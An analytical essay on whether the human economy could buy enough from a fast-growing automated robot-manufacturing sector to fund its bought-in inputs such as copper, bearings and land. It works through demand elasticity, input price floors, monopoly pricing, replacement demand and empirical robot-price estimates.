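# Whether the human economy can absorb the output of a rapidly growing robot-manufacturing sector

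## Why an automated sector would need customers

The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that if machines could do all the work in manufacturing, physical output would double in about a year or less, instead of once in several decades as it does now. At present the supply of workers limits how much an economy can make, because an extra factory is of little use when nobody is free to run it. Robots that could run factories and build more robots and factories would remove that limit, and each round of output would add to the capacity for the next.

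Estimates of how fast a robot-manufacturing sector could grow are based on physical requirements such as steel, electricity and construction time, and mostly leave out money. Money matters once the factories need something they cannot make, because its owner will want payment. The *automated sector* here means the factories, mines, power plants and data centers that run almost without human labor and use much of their output to expand. The *human-run economy* is everyone else: the households, firms and governments that buy the sector's products and sell it what it lacks. The question is whether the automated sector could earn enough from the human-run economy to keep buying from it while doubling in size every year.

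### How fast robots could build robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar describe the loop in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they label a rough research note, published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that works on advanced AI. They imagine a large array of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that the array as a whole reproduces, rather than a single robot copying itself. The array has to do many kinds of work. For computer chips alone, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists mining and transporting the raw materials, and building and operating the chip factories.

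Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the sector could double by comparing what a factory makes in a year with what the factory is worth. A $1 billion plant that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year could duplicate itself in a year. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the figures are printed as billions in the note, evidently by mistake), which implies a doubling time of about two years. That ratio leaves out the cost of labor, but they think running factories around the clock would more than make up for it, and that AI management could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, bringing it to roughly a year or less. A second method, based on how soon a robot would earn back its cost, gives much the same answer. At the end of their appendix, they more cautiously put the first real-world doublings at "a few years".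 The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, replaced that single ratio with an account of the whole supply chain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other industry. The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the US tables from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. The entries for aluminum smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminum, and the entries for aircraft show how much aluminum goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project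 American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

From such tables one can compute a maximum growth rate, which carries the name of the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes and nobody consumes anything. An economy with only one product shows the logic. Say that each dollar of output uses up *a* dollars of materials, needs *d* dollars a year to replace worn-out machines, and requires *b* dollars' worth of machines to produce. What remains for new machines is 1 − *a* − *d*, and the growth rate is

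*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

With made-up values of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.80, the growth rate *g* is 0.625 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or 1.1 years. Binder does this calculation for 398 industries at once. The same balance has to hold for every good, so the steel mills must make enough steel for the machine makers, who must make enough machines for the mills. Only one mix of industries can sustain the maximum growth rate, and it is very different from that of the present American economy. Machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

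Binder begins with free labor and then adds costs one at a time. The two columns differ in how hard the plants run.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year, round-the-clock staffing with normal downtime | Growth rate per year, every plant running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| + cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
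| + delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| + consumption by people (one illustrative savings rule) | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The fourth row gives the headline result, growth of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 1.2 years down to nine months. The last row is more relevant to the question of customers because it is the only one in which people receive any of the output. Its doubling time is longer, between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

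Later installments move these numbers in both directions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries choose production methods that suit cheap robot labor, including some from as far back as 1947. Growth rises to a rate of 1 to 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months, though Binder does not recompute the depletion of resources. In the fourth part, energy is the slowest thing to reproduce, and a switch to today's solar panels cuts the maximum rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year. Binder's essay plays down the effect of a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips, but in the first part of the series that rise cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, before any allowance for delays or depletion.

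The Forethought and Binder estimates are not fully independent, because they share a method and a country's statistics, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison of output with capital. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be. Both also describe what the machines could do if somebody put them to work on it. Binder, who posts as djbinder, told a reader that the calculation assumes the research behind AI and robot workers is already complete. Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, since growth may stay below the maximum rate for reasons unrelated to materials such as steel.

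### When some inputs still come from outside

The estimates by Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder both assume full automation. Binder also sets exports to zero and treats the economy as closed, and the essay states that the autonomous sector needs no human labor and no inputs from the rest of the economy. Under these assumptions, the sector doesn't need customers because it buys nothing from outside and so needs no revenue.

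Binder does consider the case in which automation is nearly complete. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder argues, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the workers whom robots displace from the other 19 tasks can move to the one that remains. If production doubles every year, that growth would take a little over four years, by which time Binder expects the last tasks to be automated too. The argument correctly shows that there would be enough workers. But those workers would presumably want something in return for their work, and the argument does not cover what the sector would give them.

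Suppose a firm's robots build nearly all of the next generation of robots, casting the frames, winding the motors and assembling the parts without a human in the building. The firm still buys precision bearings from a company with human machinists, copper from a mining group and land for each new plant from a farmer. These are its *bought-in inputs*, the materials, parts, energy, land and services that the automated sector cannot yet supply for itself. If the firm makes 100,000 robots this year and plans to make 200,000 next year, it will need twice as many bearings and, unless the design changes, twice as much copper. The bearing company needs dollars to pay its workers, and the farmer might accept one or two robots as payment for the land, but probably not forty.

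Some of these purchases would stop sooner than others. A sector that can make robots will probably learn to make bearings. Copper would be harder to stop buying. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would mean mining roughly as much again, from poorer ore. Binder estimates that the equipment needed per ton would rise 1.4-fold for an economy twice the present size and 3.3-fold for one ten times the size, though aluminum could replace copper in many uses. Land would be the hardest to stop buying, because nobody manufactures it. Even if robots did all the digging at a copper mine, the deposit would still belong to a company or a state, which would want a royalty. So a sector that employs no people may still have to pay some, unless it already owns the land it needs.

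Investors could cover an automated sector's costs for a while. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a simple model in which they divert a share of national income into an autonomous sector that takes in goods and services from outside and reinvests everything it makes. The economy's total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13 percent of national income a year. It still doubles in about twelve if they divert only 0.1 percent, because the sector's own growth soon exceeds the investment. But the sector in this model sells nothing, and its outside inputs are a steady fraction of a roughly constant economy. That is enough if it needs outside inputs only to get started. If a firm needs twice the copper to make twice the robots, however, its copper bill grows as fast as its output, and a fixed yearly subsidy no longer covers the bill after a few doublings.

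At that point the robot maker has to sell either robots or other things its robots make. Either way it gives up some growth, because those robots are not building the next factory. The mix of output that maximizes growth is mostly construction, machinery and metal, which few households have any use for, so the sector would have to make things it would not otherwise make to earn revenue. How much growth it gives up depends on how many robots, houses or hours of computing it takes to buy a ton of copper.

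A commenter on Binder's first post raised the same difficulty, starting from demand. The commenter argued that everything made today is made because some human ultimately wants it, so an economy that humans control should grow no faster than their desire for more goods. The commenter asked "Who is buying a car every other day?" in response to talk of output doubling every month.

A household that buys a car every ten years would have to buy one every other day after output had doubled about eleven times, which would take eight to thirteen years at Binder's pace. The household would lose interest in cars long before then and might want a bigger house or a cleaning robot instead. Another reader rejected the premise, saying that factories can expand without any consumers, but that claim needs its own argument.

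If the sector has to buy bearings, copper and land from outside, it must sell enough to outsiders to pay for them. Its ability to do so depends on what it could sell them in large quantities, whether their demand would grow as fast as its output, and whether that output would push prices down so far that sales no longer covered these purchases.

The *price elasticity of demand*, or E, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If robots become one percent cheaper and buyers take two percent more of them, E is 2 and the robot makers' revenue rises. If buyers take only half a percent more, E is 0.5 and revenue falls, even though the makers sell more robots. Demand is *elastic* when E is above 1 and *inelastic* when it is below 1. E can change as a product spreads. A family may be delighted with its first household robot and glad of a second, but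 have no use for a fifth at any price. The point at which people want little more of a good, however cheap it becomes, is called *satiation*.

None of this shows up in the growth estimates. Binder explains that they measure physical output and don't convert it into national income, because once machines make everything, goods become so cheap that the conversion loses its meaning. The economist Philip Trammell similarly argues that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in measured GDP, or the reverse. One standard measure of consumption growth weights each good's growth by its *spending share*, the part of buyers' total spending that goes to it. A good that takes 20 percent of spending and grows by 50 percent a year adds ten percentage points to that measure. If the good becomes so cheap that it takes only 2 percent of spending, the same growth adds one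 point.

Physical output is a sensible measure for Binder's purposes, because an army fights with the drones it has, whatever they cost. Cheaper robots benefit buyers, but the robot maker has to pay for copper from its sales revenue, and copper may not get cheaper too. Early in the build-out, Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise for a time as investors bid up the prices of machinery and construction labor.

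## How falling prices change what the sector can afford to buy

An automated sector that doubles its output has to find buyers for twice as many goods. Unless those buyers have become richer or changed their tastes, they will buy the extra goods only at a lower price. The example below uses invented numbers to work out whether the sector could then still pay for its copper, bearings and land.

Suppose robot makers sell 100,000 robots a year at $20,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. Each robot needs $6,000 of inputs bought from outside the sector, which is 30 percent of its price, and the sector's own machines supply the rest. For now, the price of the inputs and the income of the human-run economy stay the same.

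### How revenue changes as sales grow

If a price cut of one percent raises sales by E percent, then selling one percent more takes a price cut of about 1/E percent. When E is the same at every price, the quantity sold *Q* depends on the price *P* as follows, with *A* standing for the size of the market:

*Q* = *A* × *P*^(−E)

Turned around, the price is proportional to *Q*^(−1/E). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to

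*Q* × *Q*^(−1/E) = *Q*^(1 − 1/E)

The exponent is negative when E is below 1, zero when E is exactly 1 and positive when E is above 1. An eightfold rise in sales, to 800,000 robots a year, then has very different results:

| E | Price per robot | Yearly revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $313 | $0.25 billion | falls to one eighth |
| 1 | $2,500 | $2 billion | none |
| 1.5 | $5,000 | $4 billion | doubles |
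| 3 | $10,000 | $8 billion | quadruples |

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles* (1838), the French economist Cournot wanted statisticians to divide all important goods into those whose revenue would rise after a price cut and those whose revenue would fall, since many economic problems have different solutions in the two cases. He argued that halving the price of violins or telescopes would probably not double their sales, because only people with the training and leisure to use them want them. But he thought that sales of most manufactured goods change much more than in proportion to price. That would put robots among the goods whose revenue rises after a price cut, at least at first.

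Trade economists call the unfavorable case immiserizing growth, in which a country's expanding export industry pushes down the price of its exports so far that the country ends up poorer. *Immiserizing Growth* (Bhagwati, 1958) shows that this can happen only if the rest of the world's demand for those exports is inelastic or the growth reduces the country's own production of the goods it imports. The danger is greater if the country makes few of those goods and cannot easily switch to making more. An automated sector that exports robots and imports copper resembles such a country. This suggests that a sector able to make most of its own parts and metals would be less at risk from falling robot prices, even with inelastic demand.

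### The price floor set by bought-in inputs

Rising revenue is not enough, because the cost of inputs rises too. Inputs for 800,000 robots cost $4.8 billion, and in the table above, revenue covers that cost only when E is 3. When E is 1.5, revenue doubles to $4 billion, but the robot makers are still $0.8 billion short of the cost of their inputs.

The limit is easiest to see per robot. A robot that contains $6,000 of copper, bearings and other purchases cannot sell for less than $6,000 for long, however cheaply the sector's own machines do the remaining work. The price can therefore fall to 30 percent of its starting level and no further. Since sales grow in proportion to *P*^(−E), the largest possible rise in sales is

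(1 / 0.3)^E

which is 1.8-fold at an E of 0.5, 3.3-fold at 1, 6.1-fold at 1.5 and 37-fold at 3. If output doubled roughly every year, as Binder calculates it could, the sector would reach the limit after about ten months in the least favorable of these cases and after a little over five years in the most favorable. More elastic demand delays the limit without removing it.

These figures assume that the sector sells every robot it makes, but a sector that is building new factories would keep some for itself. Those robots also need copper and bearings, but they bring in no money. If the sector keeps half its robots, each sale has to cover the inputs for two, and the lowest workable price is $12,000. That price would be lower if bought-in inputs started at less than 30 percent, which is possible.

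| E | Inputs 30% of price, all robots sold | Inputs 30% of price, half the robots kept | Inputs 10% of price, all robots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 3.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 6.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 | 37-fold | 4.6-fold | 1,000-fold |

If the sector keeps half the robots, its possible growth at an E of 3 falls from 37-fold to less than 5-fold. Needing fewer inputs raises the limit. Each time the sector halves the cost of the inputs in a robot, for example by learning to make its own bearings, its sales can double E more times before reaching the limit. With an E of 1.5, that allows another year and a half of growth at Binder's pace.

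The hard floor depends on a robot needing a fixed amount of each input. Real producers can often use less of an input when it becomes expensive compared with what they sell. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models trading countries whose producers can do this. When a country accumulates machines faster than the others, its export prices still fall, but this lowers the return on building more machines only gradually. If imports make up 30 percent of costs, halving export prices reduces the return by about a fifth. If they make up 5 percent, the reduction is about 3 percent. So an automated sector that could easily do without its bought-in inputs would slow down over many doublings instead of stopping abruptly.

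In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, even a small amount of trade brings every country to the same long-run growth rate. A country that saves more or has better technology ends up richer than the others, but it does not outgrow them forever. Applied to the robot sector, this result counts against an industrial explosion. However, the model treats each country as a tiny part of the world, and a sector that came to dwarf the human-run economy would not fit that assumption.

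### Growth in buyers' income

So far the human-run economy has had a fixed income. If its income *Y* grows and it spends the same share of that income on robots at any given price, revenue is proportional to

*Y*^(1/E) × *Q*^(1 − 1/E)

Acemoglu and Ventura derive a formula of the same form for a country's income, with the country's own capital in place of *Q* and world income in place of *Y*. When outside income and robot sales both double, revenue also doubles and the price of a robot does not have to fall.

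Outside income would have to grow very fast for this to help much. Once the price has reached its floor, sales can rise only as fast as demand rises at that price. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double, so robot sales would double in 23 years instead of every year. Sales would grow somewhat faster if people spent a growing share of their income on robots as they became richer. If the quantity bought rose by 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in income (an *income elasticity of demand* of 2), sales at the floor price would double in about 12 years. The sector's own spending on inputs could also speed this up, because part of it becomes buyers' income.

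Acemoglu and Ventura also tried to measure how strongly growth depresses export prices. They found no simple relationship across countries between 1965 and 1985, because better technology or more popular products can raise both a country's output and its export prices. To isolate growth that came from accumulating capital, they used the fact that countries starting far below their long-run income tend to accumulate faster. Each extra percentage point of this growth went with a decline of about 0.6 percentage points in export prices relative to import prices, which corresponds to an E of 2.6 for a country's exports as a whole.

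In the robot example, an E of 2.6 would allow sales to grow about 23-fold, or four and a half doublings. But the estimate is for countries that exported thousands of products and were growing by a few percent a year, so it is weak evidence about a single product whose output doubles annually.

In their model, a country that makes more kinds of goods doesn't need to sell as much of each one, so its prices fall less. Doubling the number of products has the same effect on revenue as doubling outside income. A sector that could make robots, houses and medical equipment would therefore reach its limit later than one that made only robots, as long as each new product attracted money that buyers were not already spending on the sector's other goods.

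### Using fewer inputs per robot

The robot makers could also keep growing by steadily reducing what they buy for each robot. Let *d* be the percentage by which input needs per robot fall when output grows by one percent (it has nothing to do with the *d* for worn-out machines in the growth formula earlier). Input cost per robot is then proportional to *Q*^(−*d*), while the price is proportional to *Q*^(−1/E). The price stays above the input cost indefinitely if it falls no faster, which requires *d* to be at least 1/E, or

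E × *d* ≥ 1

At an E of 3, inputs per robot have to fall by 21 percent each time output doubles. At 1.5 they have to fall by 37 percent, and at 1 by half. At 0.5 they have to fall by three quarters, so the sector's total purchases would halve with each doubling of output. If inputs per robot fall more slowly than this, the sector can still grow for longer than it could without any savings. With an E of 1.5 and a *d* of one third, sales can grow 37-fold instead of 6.1-fold.

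It would be very unusual for a sector's total purchases to shrink while its output grows. Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory*, examined 57 cases, covering many materials and a few modern products, to see whether technical progress reduces total material use once people respond to lower prices by consuming more. They found no case in which it did, even in information technology. Industries commonly use less material per unit, but they seem rarely to save enough to reduce their total use as output grows, which an automated sector facing inelastic demand would have to do.

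Solar panels provide a measured value of *d*. Manufacturers print fine silver lines on solar cells to collect the current, and they buy the silver on the world market. *The silver learning curve for photovoltaics and projected silver demand* (Hallam, Kim and colleagues, 2023) estimated that silver use per watt falls by 20.3 percent with every doubling of cumulative production. When output grows at a steady rate, this gives a *d* of about 0.33. If robot makers reduced their inputs at this speed, they could keep expanding only if E stayed at about 3 or above.

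Module prices have fallen faster than that. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap, calculates a learning rate of 26 percent for prices between 1976 and 2025. If both trends continued and the price of silver stayed the same, silver's share of the module price would rise by about 8 percent (not percentage points) with every doubling.

Silver has become a much larger share of the price of a solar module in the last few years, entirely because the metal itself became more expensive. It made up about 10 percent of the cost of a module in early 2021, according to pv magazine's *Silver currently accounts for 10% of PV module costs* (2021). By June 2026 the silver in a typical cell cost about 2.5 cents per watt, as PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 9 cents per watt that modules sold for at the end of 2025. Over the same period,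 silver rose from about $26 to $76 an ounce. At the old silver price its share would still be about 9 percent, so manufacturers had cut silver use roughly as fast as module prices fell.

The solar industry may have helped make silver more expensive. It used about 7,200 tons in 2025, more than a fifth of the world's supply. A sector that doubled its purchases every year would soon be a large buyer in many markets, and assuming fixed input prices would then overstate how much it could buy.

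Solar manufacturers are responding by switching to copper. The roadmap projects that silver-based contacts will shrink to 8 percent of the market for one advanced type of cell by 2036. For the most common type, it projects that silver use per watt will fall 37 percent within a decade, from about 10 to 6.3 milligrams. Robot makers facing an E of 1.5 would need the same 37 percent reduction across all their bought-in inputs each time output doubled, which at Binder's pace would be every year.

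Advanced AI might make such savings easier to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century's worth of technical progress in a decade, and much of that could go into cheaper materials and better designs. Their illustration of robot costs is less extreme and supposes that robots get about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, as solar panels did, so that a 100,000-fold increase makes them 97.5 percent cheaper. If prices fell in line with costs, E would have to average about 3.1 over the whole range for buyers to take 100,000 times as many robots.

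### Why demand cannot stay elastic

The condition looks achievable at an E of 3, where a *d* of one third is enough. But E cannot stay at any fixed value above 1 if buyers' total spending is limited, because revenue would then keep growing with sales until it exceeded that limit.

Suppose the $2 billion that people spend on robots is 5 percent of their total spending of $40 billion. Robot revenue can then grow at most 20-fold. At an E of 3, it would reach that limit when unit sales had grown 89-fold. The 1,000-fold growth in the last column of the table above would require revenue of $200 billion, five times buyers' total spending. So the constant-E formula is a reasonable guide only while robots take a small part of people's budgets.

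If buyers spent all their money on robots, halving the price again would let them buy twice as many, and E would be 1. In practice E would drop before buyers reached that point, because people keep paying for food, housing and other things the sector does not sell.

Cournot gave another reason, which does not depend on budgets. People use a finite amount of any good even when it is free, so revenue approaches zero as the price does. Revenue is also zero when the price is so high that nobody buys, so it must peak at some price in between. Below that price, further cuts reduce revenue. An automated sector that keeps lowering its prices will eventually pass this peak for every product, though how soon is likely to vary a great deal between them.

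When buyers spend less on robots, the money they save may also drive up the price of the sector's inputs. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) analyzes an economy with one good that automation makes ever cheaper and another in fixed supply, such as land. As the automated good's price approaches zero, total spending on it can rise, stay level or fall, depending on how quickly buyers lose interest in additional units. The price of the fixed good rises exactly when spending on the automated good falls. The automated sector buys no land in the model. If it did, inelastic demand would both reduce its revenue and raise the price of land for new factories.

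### Competing sellers and a single seller

Robot makers who see revenue falling could sell fewer robots, but the more makers there are, the less likely they are to do so. Cournot explained this with a mineral spring whose water costs nothing to produce. A sole owner who asks 100 francs a liter finds few customers, so he lowers the price until revenue is highest, where E equals 1. If two people own identical springs, each gets the full price for an extra liter while the other bears half of the loss from the lower price, so together they sell more than a sole owner would. Cournot's equations imply that two owners increase sales until E is 1/2, and ten owners until E is 1/10, well into the range where additional sales reduce their combined revenue.

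When production has costs and there are too many sellers for any one of them to affect the price, each seller expands until the price equals the cost of making one more unit. For robot makers whose own machines work almost for free, that cost is mostly bought-in inputs. Competition therefore lowers the price to that cost, and robot makers have nothing left after covering it.

Owners of mines and land can do better, even when they compete. In mining and farming, each additional ton usually costs more to produce than the last, and the price has to cover the most expensive ton that buyers want, so owners of good deposits and fertile fields earn a surplus. In a competitive market, much of the gain from cheap robots would then go to robot buyers and the owners of ore and land.

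A single seller could keep its revenue up by using some of its robots itself instead of selling them all. Suppose E is 0.5, the unfavorable case, and output doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 robots. If competing makers sell all of them, the price drops to $5,000 and revenue falls to $1 billion, less than the $1.2 billion the inputs cost. A single seller can keep selling 100,000 robots at $20,000 and put the other 100,000 to work in its own mines and factories. Its revenue stays at $2 billion, enough to pay for the inputs of up to 333,000 robots a year. It could earn even more by selling fewer robots at a higher price, until hiring a person becomes cheaper than buying a robot.

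When demand is elastic, the single seller sells more than it did at first, but far less than competing firms would. At an E of 3, its most profitable price is $9,000, one and a half times the input cost. It sells about 1.1 million robots a year at that price, and its $3.3 billion profit can buy the inputs for another 550,000 that it keeps. Competing firms end up selling 3.7 million at $6,000, which makes the sector larger, but they have no money left to buy inputs for robots of their own or to pay for the next factory. At an E of 1.5, the single seller hardly expands its sales, because its most profitable price is $18,000.

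Even a single seller faces this limit, because its highest possible profit pays for a fixed number of additional robots each year. Adding 550,000 robots a year is steady growth, but doubling the total every year would require the number added to double too. To keep doubling, the seller would still need rising outside income or falling input needs. It might gain a little more by also acting as the single buyer of copper and holding down the price it pays.

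Several firms could agree to act as a single firm, but Cournot doubted that such agreements would last without a formal commitment, because each firm can earn more for a while by selling extra. The solar industry has had similar trouble limiting output. PV Tech attributes the steep fall in module prices in 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and the slight recovery in 2025 mainly to Chinese energy market reforms that froze plans for new factories.

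A government can also impose restraint through an export tax. The Richmond Fed (a regional bank of the US central bank) explains that the country then acts as a monopolist, because the tax reduces the quantity that reaches foreign buyers and so raises the price they pay. The country gets a higher price but trades less, so the best tax balances the two.

Bhagwati's later paper, *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969), applies this to the country whose growth made it poorer. If the country had taxed its trade at the best rate, expansion could not have made it worse off. The tax prevents losses from price falls that the country's own exports cause, but the country can still lose if foreign demand for those exports falls. By the same reasoning, a robot seller with complete control of its market would still lose revenue if the human-run economy had less money to spend.

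## Robots as a product: demand for machines that replace labor

The examples so far used made-up values of E. There is some evidence on how buyers respond when robots, the obvious product for a robot-making sector to sell, get cheaper.

A firm buys a robot because it expects the robot's work to bring in more than the robot costs. Economists call this *derived demand*, because the number of robots firms want depends on what people will pay for the goods and services robots produce. A warehouse operator with no more parcels to move won't buy another robot, even at a very low price.

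### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor costing $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar start from a robot costing about $100,000 and American manual workers who earn about $40,000 a year. They suppose one robot does the work of six people, because it works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour. It would then earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months.

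Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their estimate of how quickly robots could double in number from five months to between one and two years, to account for the cost of expanding production so fast. Today's robot prices are based on spreading a factory's cost over many years. If that period is ten years and the robot population is to double in one, each new factory has to earn back its cost ten times as fast. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than taking a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to about a year or less, because AI would do the design and office work that may now make up half the cost of a robot.

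Both calculations value the robot's work at today's wages, which is reasonable for the first robots because they compete with people. Once there are hundreds of millions of robots, they will mostly compete with one another, and an hour of robot work could sell for far less than $30. The table shows how long a robot running around the clock would then take to earn back its price. The $6,000 robot is the one from the earlier example whose price has fallen to the cost of its purchased inputs.

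| Price of an hour of robot work | $30,000 robot | $6,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 6 weeks | 8 days |
| $3 | 14 months | 12 weeks |
| $0.50 | 6.8 years | 16 months |

These payback times leave out electricity, repairs and computing. If those cost 25 cents an hour, the $30,000 robot takes almost 14 years to pay for itself when its work is worth 50 cents an hour, and it may well wear out before then.

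A price of 50 cents an hour is plausible. A $30,000 robot that works continuously for ten years costs 34 cents an hour plus running costs. Owners who have already paid for their robots would accept less, since any price above the running cost is better than leaving a robot idle.

The payback time also determines how fast owners can expand a fleet from its own earnings. If they spend everything their robots earn on more robots at the same price, the fleet doubles in about 0.69 times the payback time. A fleet of the $30,000 robots doubles in nine and a half months if each earns $3 an hour, which is fast enough for an industrial explosion, but takes almost five years if each earns 50 cents.

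Buyers who see prices falling will also consider future prices. Suppose an hour of robot work sells for $3 today and the price halves every year, as it would if the amount of robot work doubled annually and demand for it had an E of 1. The $30,000 robot would then take 27 months to pay for itself, instead of 14 at a constant price. If the price started at $2, the robot would never pay for itself, because all the work it could ever do would bring in only about $25,000. Firms that expected this would wait until robots were cheaper.

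### The world wage bill as a ceiling on early demand

The first capable robots will mostly do work that people now do for pay, and an employer will not pay more for robots than it saves in wages. The world's wage bill is therefore a rough ceiling on what the human-run economy would spend on robot labor at first. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of that income (the *labor share*), so the wage bill is about $60 trillion. Some of that pays for office work that needs software more than robots. If half of the wage bill pays for physical work, the ceiling for robots is about $30 trillion a year.

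The present market is tiny by comparison. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, valued industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Yearly spending could double almost eleven times before it reached $30 trillion.

In the first years, a shortage of customers is unlikely to hold back production of robots that can do most physical jobs. Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AI matching human workers. The world's roughly 3.6 billion workers put in about 7 trillion hours a year, assuming 2,000 hours each. Fifty million robots running around the clock would supply about 6 percent of that.

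But the most that robots could earn by replacing human labor falls as their work gets cheaper. People earn $60 trillion a year for roughly 7 trillion hours of work, or a little over $8 an hour. A billion robots working around the clock could supply all those hours, but at 50 cents an hour they would earn only $4.4 trillion a year. Robot owners could earn $60 trillion at that price only if buyers employed almost 14 billion robots, more than one and a half for every person on Earth.

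Buyers might want many more hours of labor than people now work for pay. The wage bill leaves out the cooking and cleaning that households do for themselves, as well as services that few can now afford, such as a night nurse or a full-time gardener. However, workers who lose their wages to robots will have less to spend on what robots produce.

### When buyers own enough robots

Robots last for years, so sales depend on how fast buyers are adding to their stock as well as on how many robots they want. Once buyers have enough, they buy robots only to replace worn-out ones, which is called *replacement demand*.

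Suppose buyers want one billion robots, each of which lasts ten years. Output starts at one million a year and doubles annually. After ten years the makers have filled the market by selling 1.023 billion robots, 512 million of them in the tenth year. From then on, buyers need about 100 million a year on average to replace worn-out robots, so about four fifths of the makers' capacity goes unused.

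Sales could fall even further at first. If every robot lasted exactly ten years, makers would sell only one million robots in year 11, to replace those sold in year 1. They would sell two million the next year, and sales would not return to 512 million until year 20. In practice, some robots would break early and others would last longer, which would smooth out the cycle.

The drop is so large because growth is so fast. If output doubled only once every ten years, makers would be selling about 134 million robots a year when buyers owned one billion, and sales would then fall by about a quarter, to 100 million. An industry that doubles its output every year builds half of all the robots it has ever made in the last year before the market fills, so it ends up with far more capacity than replacement demand can use.

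A bigger market would delay this only briefly. If buyers wanted ten billion robots instead of one billion, output could keep doubling for only a little over three more years. Owners might replace their robots early to get better models, as many people do with phones. But replacing a billion robots every three years would take 333 million a year, about a third less than the makers built at their peak. The makers could use the surplus robots in their own mines and factories, as long as they still had enough revenue to pay for the inputs they buy.

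Replacing old robots is already a sizable part of the market for industrial robots. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, while the number in use grew by 9 percent to 5 million. The net gain was about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced retired ones. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito explain in *Robots and Employment* (2022) that the IFR estimates retirements by assuming that a robot stops working after 12 years.

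In some countries, yearly robot sales have already stopped growing. South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019. Japan, an early adopter, installed 36,219 in 2025, 19 percent fewer than the year before. Adachi and colleagues show that Japan's robot stock per worker rose rapidly in the 1980s and has been flat or falling since the 1990s. They attribute the decline to aging robots and a shrinking manufacturing sector, in which new investment brought low returns. The decline shows that owners do not always replace a robot when it wears out, though it isn't quite satiation, since factories still had plenty of work that people did by hand.

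### How buyers have responded to cheaper robots

Adachi and colleagues also measured E. They used a yearly survey of Japanese robot makers from 1978 to 2017 that records the number and value of robots shipped to each industry for each type of task, such as welding or assembly. Dividing value by number gives an average price. Welding robots became steadily cheaper, while the price of assembly robots fell less. Robot prices therefore fell more for carmakers, which use many welding robots, than for electronics firms.

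They compare 13 industries over time and estimate that a one percent fall in price raised the number of robots in use by 1.54 percent. Their estimates range from 1.18 to 1.85, depending on which other influences they account for. The statistical margin of error around the main estimate runs from about 0.97 to 2.12, so it does not quite rule out an E of 1, at which lower prices bring in no extra revenue.

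If bought-in inputs started at 30 percent of a robot's price and the sector sold every robot it made, sales could grow 6.4-fold at an E of 1.54 before the price fell to the cost of those inputs. The limit is 4.1-fold at an E of 1.18 and 9.3-fold at 1.85. A sector that doubled its sales every year would reach these limits in two to a little over three years.

The true value may be lower, because robots became more capable over those four decades as well as cheaper. Adachi and colleagues say that their estimate combines the two effects and that they cannot separate them. They also found that a one percent fall in robot prices went with a 0.26 percent fall in the prices of the goods that robots helped to make (excluding electrical machinery, for which the price data are unreliable). Robots were a very small part of production costs, so cheaper robots alone could hardly have had that effect,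 which hints at how much their improved abilities mattered.

Comparing industries may also exaggerate the response. When robots become cheaper for carmakers in particular, cars become cheaper relative to other goods, and carmakers can draw spending away from those goods. If robots became cheaper for every industry at once, no industry would have that advantage.

The price data, however, cover only the robot itself, not the cost of installing it and fitting it into a production line. If that cost fell more slowly than the robot's price, the full price of using a robot fell by less than the data show, and buyers were more sensitive to it than the estimate implies.

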